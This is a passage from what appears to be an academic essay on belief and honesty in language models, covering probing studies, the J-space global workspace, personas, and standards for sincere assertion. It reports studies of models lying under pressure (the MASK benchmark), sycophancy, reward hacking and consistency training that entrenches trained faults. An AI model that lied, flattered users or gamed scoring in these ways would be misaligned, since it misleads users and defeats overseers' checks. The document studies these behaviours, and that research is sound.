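Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested this idea with prompts that contradict something the model knows. One attributes to the BBC the claim that New York is France's capital, then asks what the capital is. The model reasons in writing before it answers. To find out what a vector from this reasoning carries, the researchers put it into a separate run, in place of "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If the continuation mentions Paris, the vector counts as carrying Paris. They repeat this for many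 layers and positions, and calculate

difference = share of vectors carrying the remembered answer − share carrying the suggested answer

For example, if 60% of the vectors carry Paris and 25% carry New York, the difference is 0.35. The table gives the median differences for factual questions.

| Prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Neutral mention of the other answer ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
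| False claim with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False claim from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False claim from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| False claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The researchers then added a vector carrying the rejected answer while the model reasoned, stopping just before the final answer. This moved the gap between the two answers' logits in the expected direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of factual questions, depending on the model and the answer, compared with 50% by chance. A shift counted as a success even if the final answer stayed the same, for example if the gap in favour of Paris fell from 5 to 4.

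This is evidence that the vectors influence the answer, but calling them beliefs is harder to justify. A vector can represent "New York" while the model is arguing that New York is not the capital. Averaging over the whole response reduces this problem, as Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues intend. The last row of the table is more worrying, because a model that follows an instruction to defer to the user should reason towards New York whatever it believes. The measure therefore seems to count acceptance as belief.

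The copying heads in GPT-2 pose a similar problem for the view that whatever controls the answer is the belief, since they control the answer without representing any claim about who developed the iPhone. A defender of this view could reply that a belief must guide many different tasks, including some with no cue to defer. That would exclude the copying heads, but it also concedes that controlling the answer isn't enough to make a state a belief.

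Models can also report some of this internal state. After 30 labelled examples, Gemma and Llama classified the strength of an answer in their own activations as low, middle or high. On factual questions, they were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers injected the suggested answer into Gemma's activations without changing the text, Gemma rated it "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%.

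### The state available for report and reasoning

People can usually say what they believe and reason from it. Perhaps a model's beliefs are likewise the states it can report and reason with. This idea resembles global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small workspace they can all read.

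Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens. Instead of applying the model's final conversion directly to a vector from a middle layer, it first estimates what that vector usually contributes to the final one:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final ÷ ∂*h*ℓ

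reading at layer ℓ = softmax(*W* × norm(*J*ℓ*h*ℓ))

Here *h*ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ, and *J*ℓ records how much, on average, a small change to each number in *h*ℓ changes each number in the final vector. Suppose each vector had only one number, and raising *h*ℓ by 1 raised the final vector by 0.5 in one prompt and 1.5 in another. *J*ℓ would then be 1. The real average covers a thousand prompts and includes effects on later words, so it captures what the vector tends to make the model output in general, rather than what the model happens to output next.

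This gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the J-space.

One way to test whether the J-space affects Claude's answers is to swap two words within it. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" with "ant" exchanges the strengths of the two words, so that 3 and 0 would become 0 and 3, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Claude then answers 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps made Claude Sonnet 4.5 give the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time.

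Much of what the network represents about a concept lies outside the J-space but has little effect on what Claude reports. When Claude thought of an item and then named it, swapping only the J-space part of the concept put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, which held about 93% of the variation, did so in 5%.

The experiment most relevant to divided belief used passages in languages such as Spanish. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space and gave the model different tasks.

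| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

On the workspace view, Claude now believes that the passage is French, and its fluent Spanish is a skill, like people's ability to speak grammatically without thinking about grammar. But Claude still notices the French sentence, which is hard to do without some information that the rest is in Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports that Claude can still recall simple facts when researchers remove the most active contents of the J-space, although it can then do almost no multi-step reasoning. If only the J-space held beliefs, Claude could tell us that Paris is the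 capital of France without believing it.

A defender could say that a belief only has to be able to enter the workspace when a task calls for it. In another experiment that supports this, no numbers appeared in the J-space when Claude had to continue a passage with line breaks of the right width. When someone asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in 20 places and Claude answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to 65 but had no effect on where Claude broke the line. The information was available all along, but it entered the J-space only when Claude was asked for it. What counts as a belief then depends on what a task can call up, which brings us back to an access table.

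The J-space also lists words rather than claims. "Spanish" could be active because the passage is Spanish or because Claude is ruling Spanish out. When the researchers told Claude to ignore a concept, it appeared in the J-space more often than if they had never mentioned it. The swaps show what a word in the J-space does, but a list of active words isn't a list of beliefs. Whether Claude is conscious is a further question, which the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

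### Whatever best predicts behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, so they don't need to find a belief inside the network. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to chatbots. A good attribution predicts accurately, covers a lot of behaviour and is simple enough to use. Goldstein and Lederman propose that chatbots want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursue goals given in the prompt.

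Attributing desires along with beliefs helps explain the models trained to make mistakes for Bob. We could say that such a model believes every city east of Greenwich is in the Northern Hemisphere, or that it knows where the cities are and wants to report what Bob thinks. Both descriptions predict its answers for Bob, but only the second predicts its correct answers for Alice.

The gravity law is a harder case for interpretationists. The model uses the inverse-cube law to solve problems but doesn't defend it in a text, so neither believing the law nor lacking that belief fits both behaviors. The Kansas example showed that a desire to please whoever asks for criticism won't explain the difference. An interpretationist can attribute a different belief for each task, provided the pattern holds for new problems and new texts.

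Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also start from behaviour, but as a method, and set aside whether models have mental states. They argue that current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, since both can influence predictions, cover many subjects and be fairly coherent. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is practically at stake. Fragmented beliefs also vary between contexts, so finding them requires observing the model in many settings too. Researchers could vary the model's instructions, the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see.

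Friedman and Duede borrow an example from research on fish that find objects with electric fields. Scientists had applied electricity to the fish's whole body to map how the fish avoid jamming one another's signals. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish catch prey, and applying those narrower signals revealed a filtering mechanism they had missed. Similarly, a probe trained on plain statements could miss a state that matters only when the model is performing a task.

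This is good advice, but it isn't a reason to avoid probes. Lampinen and colleagues applied one probe across several conversations and found a change that testing on isolated questions would have missed. A probe can help find fragmented beliefs if researchers use it in varied contexts.

### Beliefs relative to conditions

Perhaps there is no single real belief to find. Once we know which law the gravity model uses in each task, we can predict what it will do, and calling one of those laws its real belief would add nothing. On this view, an access table gives all the facts about what the model believes. Elga and Rayo are a little less strict, because their rule can still attribute an overall belief to the model if the whole table fits that belief well enough.

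In such a table, a row saying that Gemma has a false claim available after the chakra conversation would be the same whether Gemma believed the claim or only accepted it, which is part of Norby's objection. Adding rows for situations where pretending would do harm could reveal the difference. If Gemma acted on the claim there too, whether it believed the claim wouldn't depend on a hidden fact about sincerity. Using this approach would require testing far more situations than researchers have tried so far.

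The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers another way to sum up a mixed table. He treats believing something as having a cluster of dispositions, such as dispositions to say it, to act on it and to be surprised if it turns out to be false. Someone with only some of these dispositions may neither fully believe it nor fail to believe it. For example, a person slowly forgetting an old acquaintance's name might recognise it at once but recall it only on some days. There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether she still believes that this is his name.

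Being in between is different from being half sure, because a model that gave the inverse-cube law a 50% probability should hedge in both tasks, and the gravity model didn't. Schwitzgebel's view seems to suit patchy knowledge best. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given her name, so it had some of the dispositions that go with knowing how they were related. The view fits the gravity model less well, because that model has a rival law that it can apply to new problems. Calling the gravity model in between is reasonable but less informative than saying which law it uses in each task.

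### Beliefs of an instance or a persona

Some conflicts might disappear if we attributed the beliefs to something other than the model. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a 2025 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, who asks what we are talking to when we talk to a chatbot. He rules out the model because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. He also rules out any particular machine, because one machine can handle many conversations at once and a single conversation can move between servers.

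A better candidate is a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation. Chalmers prefers a thread, which continues even if the service switches to a different model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance because attention carries so much information forward within one model. When Llama 3 70B predicts the next token after position 101, it can draw on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). A new model can't use the old model's stored vectors. It has to read the transcript and build its own, and could lose a plan that the old model had formed but not written down.

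They add two candidates based on personas, which they define as stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that can recur. On the instance-persona view, a new mind begins when the persona changes mid-conversation. On the model-persona view, all conversations in which a model adopts the same persona belong to one mind.

Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona persists through a conversation in a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B. A long conversation had led the model to present itself as a conscious being. When asked "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the stored vectors for its own earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged, and it called itself a language model all ten times. The persona therefore depended on more than the words of the conversation, although they describe the result as preliminary.

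The persona views offer a simple explanation of Gemma's argument with itself about consciousness. If each side is a separate persona, they can disagree as two people can, and neither contradicts itself. But Beckmann and Butlin also distinguish personas from shallower roles. They point out that Sturgeon and colleagues found truth representations largely intact when models played historical figures, but more widely changed when models had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow task. To apply the persona explanation, we would first have to know whether each side of Gemma's argument is a persona or just a role, which is much the same question as whether Gemma believes what it says there or only accepts it.

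The model-persona view also creates a conflict. Suppose two users talk to the same persona, and one credibly reports that a recent event happened while the other credibly reports that it didn't. One mind would then believe both claims. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a mind would have many separate branches, and that it is no stranger for branches to believe different things than for a person to do so at different times, since different experiences explain the different beliefs in both cases.

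This reply doesn't explain the gravity law case, because the model learned nothing new between solving a problem and criticising a text. The same helpful assistant persona did both, so attributing the beliefs to the persona would still leave them divided. Attributing them to a virtual instance would avoid the conflict only as long as nobody set both tasks in the same conversation.

### A book whose pages disagree

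In the interview where he discussed bananas, Josh Batson compared a model to a book whose pages disagree. We wouldn't ask what such a book really thinks. The comparison fits how models learn, because their training text comes from many authors who contradict one another, and a model can get better at predicting all of them without adopting one author's view over another's.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. They say this confuses what training rewards with how the system works. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and we still keep track of the truth in many areas because doing so helps us reproduce.

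Changing one piece of information in a model can also change its answers to related questions, whereas editing a cake's baking temperature on one page of a book leaves the bakery's budget on another page the same. The model that learned the false temperature changed its estimates of what bakeries spend on their ovens, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the number of legs in Claude's answer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, one number predicted many of a capable model's decisions about the same patient.

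Someone who denies that models have beliefs could compare them to a spreadsheet instead. Changing one cell updates the others, and we don't conclude that the spreadsheet believes its figures, so updating is not enough for belief. But a spreadsheet follows only the formulas someone has entered, whereas the model used the oven temperature in tasks that nobody had set up to use it, and mostly kept to it when challenged. The book comparison fits GPT-2 copying "Google" from a prompt, but it fits poorly for a model that plans a bakery's budget around a false temperature and argues for that temperature when someone objects.

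## What honesty requires when internal states disagree

An honest speaker does not assert what they believe to be false. If a speaker believes both a claim and its denial, this rule forbids them to assert either one. The philosopher John Searle held that an assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker believes it, which *Straight talk* (Eriksson, 2009) describes as the orthodox view. This rule has the opposite problem, because it allows the same speaker to sincerely assert the claim and then sincerely deny it a moment later.

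### Sincerity in divided minds

One response is to specify which state determines whether a speaker is sincere. The philosopher Andreas Stokke holds that a speaker is insincere if they say something they consciously believe to be false, even if their unconscious beliefs partly support it. According to a review of his book *Lying and Insincerity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he chooses conscious beliefs because speakers can be held responsible for them. In *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, Unnsteinsson argues instead that implicit or unconscious states can also determine whether an utterance is sincere.

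Stokke and Unnsteinsson might disagree about Juliet, a character in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. She says that all races are equally intelligent, but expects less wit from a cashier who is black. She may know this about herself and want to change. Stokke can call her statement sincere because it expresses what she consciously believes, while Unnsteinsson could call it insincere.

Eriksson gives the simpler case of Michael, who wrongly believes that he likes cherries and says "Cherries, yummy". On the orthodox view he is insincere, although he is describing himself as he believes he is. Eriksson suggests that "sincerity" covers several ideas. *The Trouble with Being Sincere* (2011) argues that the simple belief account and four proposed replacements all face counterexamples.

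Stokke's answer is hard to apply to a language model, because there is no agreed way to tell which of its states, if any, are conscious. The closest substitute for conscious states is probably the information the model can report and reason with. But a model might then count as sincere while contradicting a state that guides much of its behavior, just because it can't report that state.

### Four standards

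We can instead state some possible standards in terms of a model's states and the contexts in which they occur:

- Active state: the assertion must agree with the state that is active now.
- Stable state: it must agree with the state that stays the same across contexts.
- No contradiction: the model may assert only what none of its states contradicts.
- Disclosure: if its states disagree, the model must say so.

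Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether a museum is open on Mondays, when it is actually closed. A probe measures how strongly the model represents "The museum is closed on Mondays" as true. The scores below are invented. We assume they are the model's degrees of belief, although no real probe has been shown to measure those.

| Situation | Invented probe score for "closed on Mondays" |
|---|---|
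| Plain question | 0.90 |
| Same question in French | 0.85 |
| Request to plan a week in the city | 0.80 |
| Present conversation, in which the traveller is excited about going on Monday | 0.20 |

*Immoral lies and partial beliefs* (Marsili, 2019) defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker considers more likely false than true. If we use the same threshold, a score below 0.5 means the model believes the museum is open.

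| Standard | What the model may say in the present conversation |
|---|---|
| Active state | The museum is open on Mondays |
| Stable state | The museum is closed on Mondays |
| No contradiction | Neither |
| Disclosure | It has conflicting information, so the traveller should check |

If the last score were 0.60, all four standards would allow the model to say that the museum is closed. The standards differ in what they allow only when the model's states fall on different sides of the line. Averaging wouldn't help, because a model that reported the mean of the four original scores, about 69%, would be describing a level of confidence it doesn't have in any of the four situations.

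Each standard has a weakness. If "active" just means "controlling the answer", every answer agrees with the active state, so the first standard rules out no answers. This is Norby's circularity again, and avoiding it requires another sign of what the model believes in that conversation, such as whether it books a Monday ticket. The stable-state standard depends on which contexts we count. If the table included ten conversations about eagerly awaited Monday visits, "open" would become the stable answer.

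The third standard is too strict if it covers every state a probe can read. Gemma's encoding of general facts reversed on opposite day, at least on the first probe, so under it Gemma could never honestly assert that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. The standard would have to exclude states of acceptance, which are hard to tell apart from beliefs.

Disclosure seems to help the traveller most. *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2017) supports disclosure indirectly by arguing that a speaker's duty is to help the audience believe what the speaker thinks the audience is warranted in believing. The audience's situation may differ from the speaker's, so this doesn't always mean stating one's own belief. But speakers can disclose only the conflicts they can detect. Lewis couldn't have told a fellow passenger that his beliefs about Princeton conflicted, because he hadn't yet considered them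 together.

### Copying, role-play and trained errors

The table applies the standards to false answers from earlier cases. This assumes that the internal states are beliefs and that the model asserts its answer without mentioning any conflict.

| False answer | Active state | Stable state | No contradiction | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J labels a positive review "negative" after wrong examples | Unclear | Breach | Breach | Breach |
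| Gemma affirms a false claim about chakras after the long conversation | Allowed | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| The gravity model uses the inverse-cube law to solve a problem | Allowed | No verdict | Breach | Breach |
| The baking model says that cakes bake at 450°F | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Nothing to disclose |

GPT-J's middle layers sometimes favour the right label before attention heads in later layers copy the wrong one. Whether the wrong label breaches the first standard depends on whether the copying counts as a belief, and there is little reason to think it does. GPT-J may also be continuing a pattern rather than asserting anything about the review.

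The same question arises in role-play. When a user asks Llama to play Charles Darwin, neither the user nor the model should take a remark about the aether as Llama's own claim, so none of the standards applies. Gemma's conversation about chakras is more troubling because it never clearly establishes that Gemma is playing a part. A user who joined at the end could take Gemma's answers as medical advice.

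A model can be honest while repeating an error it was trained on. The baking model uses 450°F in related tasks and mostly defends it, so telling it to be honest wouldn't correct the error. The gravity model, however, can reject its own law when asked what is false in a text. Asking it to review its solution might reveal the conflict, and it could then warn a student who relied on that solution.

### How MASK decides what a model believes

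Researchers who measure honesty have to choose a standard for it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate honesty from accuracy, because a model that knows more will give more true answers whether or not it is more honest. Its 1,500 scenarios give a model a reason to state a particular falsehood, for example while drafting a press statement.

The researchers compare the model's answer under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. They ask for the fact directly three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two questions about related details. If the model doesn't know or its answers to these questions conflict, they record "no belief" and don't count its answer under pressure as a lie. Another language model reads the replies and extracts the claims. On 150 examples, the resulting classifications matched manual labels 86.4% of the time.

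Larger models passed the consistency checks more often. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with the honesty score, which is the share of scenarios in which the model doesn't lie. The table gives percentages for five models, all much older than today's best. The "neither" column is the remainder after honest answers and lies, and includes evasions, refusals and items on which the model had no belief.

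| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 23.5 | 57.7 | 76.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 23.0 |

The smallest Llama had the best honesty score of the models tested, but was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of scenarios. A model with few stable beliefs has few opportunities to lie, so Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the items where a model had no belief. The correlation between scale and honesty was still negative, but weaker. When they instead counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts, the correlation disappeared.

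Excluding these items is reasonable if the aim is to avoid calling confusion a lie, but it also removes many of the cases where a model is divided. If the chatbot answered "closed" to four neutral questions about the museum and "open" to the fifth, it would have no belief by this test, so nothing it told the traveller would count as a lie.

The checks can also miss states that differ between contexts, because every neutral question comes with the same instruction, "You are a helpful assistant". A model can answer these questions consistently and still have a different state active in a long conversation. MASK would then count its answer in that conversation as a lie. So would the stable-state standard, but the active-state standard might not. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding prompts that involve obvious role-play or offer new evidence.

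The benchmark also gives no credit for disclosing a conflict. Its judge treats noncommittal replies as taking no position, and the benchmark doesn't measure deception by omission. A chatbot that told the traveller about its conflicting information would score no better than one that changed the subject.

### Lies, errors and lie detectors

Suppose the chatbot tells the traveller that the museum is open when it is closed. If all its information indicates that the museum is open, the chatbot is mistaken. If it can recite the correct opening hours when asked but doesn't retrieve them while planning a trip, it has failed to use information it has, as Lucille did when she couldn't name Gretl. It is lying if it takes the museum to be closed as it answers and wants the traveller to believe it is open.

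Self-deception is harder to classify. Porcher, in *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, explains that on the traditional view, people deceive themselves in the way they deceive others, so they must hold contradictory beliefs. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, denies that self-deception must be intentional or involve contradictory beliefs. On his account, a chatbot that gave too much weight to whatever pleased the traveller could deceive itself while holding only the belief that the museum is open. The sycophancy results from Llama 3.1 8B fit this description better than they fit lying, because when the user had endorsed a wrong option, the correct one never took a strong lead at any layer. But this would count as self-deception only if something in the model worked like a motive.

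A mismatch between a probe and a model's answer can't establish that the model lied. The model may have lacked access to the probed information when it answered, or the probe may be badly calibrated. A lie may not require a mismatch either. In *Lying to others, lying to yourself, and literal self-deception*, Krstić (2023) argues that people can lie by asserting what they confidently believe is true.

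Under more common definitions of lying, a lie detector would have to show that the model was making an assertion, that the contrary internal state was a belief, and that the model could access this belief as it answered. Self-reports give some evidence of access. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive answers. But a model can retrieve information when reviewing an answer that it didn't retrieve when first giving it.

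The detector would also need evidence of why the model gave the false answer. Most definitions of lying require an intention to deceive. Stokke drops this requirement because a witness can lie in court even when everyone knows the truth. He requires only that the speaker propose to make the claim common ground, something everyone in the conversation accepts. Ren and colleagues built the intention to mislead into their scenarios and did not test for it separately.

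Researchers could test whether a model is lying by asking the same question after removing its reason to mislead. An error should usually persist, while a lie should become less common. They could also change what the model believes, since a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. For example, if a chatbot were trying to send travellers to a museum on a day it was closed, and researchers changed the chatbot's information to say that the museum closed on Tuesdays, the chatbot should start recommending Tuesdays.

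Even a perfect belief detector might not replace honest speech. In *Problems of sincerity*, Moran (2005) questions the common assumption that direct access to a speaker's beliefs would serve us as well as what the speaker tells us. This matters even more for a divided model, because the traveller couldn't tell from a list of probe scores which belief the model was prepared to stand by.

### Whether models link asserting with believing

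A model that discloses a conflict badly can produce a sentence like "The museum is open on Mondays, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert them together. This is Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, so the second half denies what the first half implied.

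Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models understand this. They used 12 models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon, Gemma 4 and Claude families, with and without reasoning. For each of 200 simple claims, they wrote three sentences and asked whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she sincerely said them:

- Moorean: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
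- Coherent: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- Contradictory: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

Nearly all the models accepted the coherent sentence most often, the Moorean one less often, and the contradictory one least often. People rank them the same way. Rewording the Moorean sentence generally made little difference, so the models were not just recognising familiar wording.

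The researchers then had Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and add "but I don't believe that" as her own comment. Her comment makes sense here because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it. The models' acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. When the first half was a remark Robin hadn't read from the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. So most of the models distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

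To find out how they do it, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and what she was doing. They asked each model what Robin would say in each situation, and separately which situation she was probably in when she said a given sentence. If a listener works out what a speaker means by imagining what they would say, the two sets of answers should fit this formula:

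probability of a situation, given the sentence ∝ prior probability of the situation × probability that Robin would say the sentence in it

If a model gives zero probability to Robin saying the sentence in some situation, the second factor is zero. The model should rule that situation out once Robin says the sentence, however likely the situation was beforehand.

One situation resembles that of a visitor to a glass skywalk who has good evidence that it is safe but can't shake the feeling that it will give way. Most of the models had her say that it isn't safe, which follows the norm "Assert only what you believe" even against the evidence. But when given the sentence "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", many of these models counted her as someone who might have said it. Depending on the model family, models treated as possible 27% to 58% of the situations they should have ruled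 out when they used reasoning, and 2% to 34% when they didn't.

This is a small conflict between two rows of an access table, one for predicting what a speaker will say and one for interpreting it. The models' written reasoning suggests where the conflict comes from. When the question gave no context, the models rejected the Moorean sentence in 70% of their reasoning traces by naming the paradox or stating a rule about sincere assertion. In none of the traces did they reason from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could assert. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, so Zheng and colleagues treat the traces only as supporting evidence.

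All their questions were about Robin. A model can know that she shouldn't assert what she doesn't believe and still assert things it doesn't believe, just as a liar can recognise other people's lies. Researchers could test whether a model's own assertions match its beliefs by first establishing what it believes, as in MASK, and then checking whether it avoids asserting the opposite when nobody has mentioned belief.

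### Training for consistency

Training a model to agree with itself might reduce the conflicts between internal states that make honesty difficult. This training made Li and colleagues' Alpaca both more consistent and more accurate. But it strengthens whatever the model already does reliably, which may include faults.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. They first trained models to misbehave in a specific way, then applied seven methods of consistency training. Five generate answers and train the model on the ones a consistency procedure selects or revises. The other two use pairs of prompts, one with a cue that invites the bad behaviour and one without. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and activation consistency training (ACT) teaches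 it to produce matching internal activations for both.

| Trained fault | Runs in which the fault became less common, all seven methods | Average change with BCT | Average change with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
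| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The sycophantic models had learned from conversations in which users correctly gave the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. In the test, a user might say that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is actually 6. Consistency training usually made the models more likely to agree with wrong answers like this.

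Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grew because it is a stable habit. Nearly all the sycophantic replies followed the same pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. Training a model on its own answers without selecting among them also reduced reward hacking but didn't increase sycophancy, so the way these methods select or revise answers seems to matter for sycophancy.

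The increase occurred almost entirely in base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In a comparison of Llama models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-trained ones. Africa and Mani also cite earlier work in which ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were already mostly good. They did not test models that deceive strategically, but they expect such deception to be a coherent habit too.

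After this training, a model may give the false answer in so many contexts that the stable-state standard allows that answer. Africa and Mani measured behaviour, so the correct divisor might still be encoded inside the model. Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar gap between output and representation. Fine-tuning models to speak as historical characters changed what they said but had little effect on their representations of truth. Training aimed at a model's character changed these representations somewhat more, most clearly in the larger model.

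*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap in a number-guessing game. For most models, the implicit choice of number drifted at some point in every game. Reasoning sometimes made the visible answers more consistent, as in DeepSeek-V3.1, but it may have made the implicit choice less stable. An evaluator who read only the answers would think such a model had improved.

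Researchers can instead train a model to describe its behaviour more accurately. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's explanations match its behaviour, or the reverse. Training the explanations led the model to state rules that better predicted which requests it would refuse. Training the explanations is closer to disclosure because it can reveal an inconsistent policy without first making it consistent. Training the behaviour to match a stated rule could make the behaviour better or worse, depending on the rule.

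*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit false answers when asked about them afterwards, and tested whether this honesty carried over to other situations. To separate belief from truth, the researchers chose hard questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. The wider gain in honesty mostly disappeared when they trained the model to admit errors according to the real facts, but much of it returned when the admissions followed the model's own mistaken answer. Honesty training seems to work better when it follows what the model believes, even if the belief is false. But the experiment used questions on which the model had a settled wrong answer, so it doesn't show which admission trainers should reward when the model's answer changes with the context.
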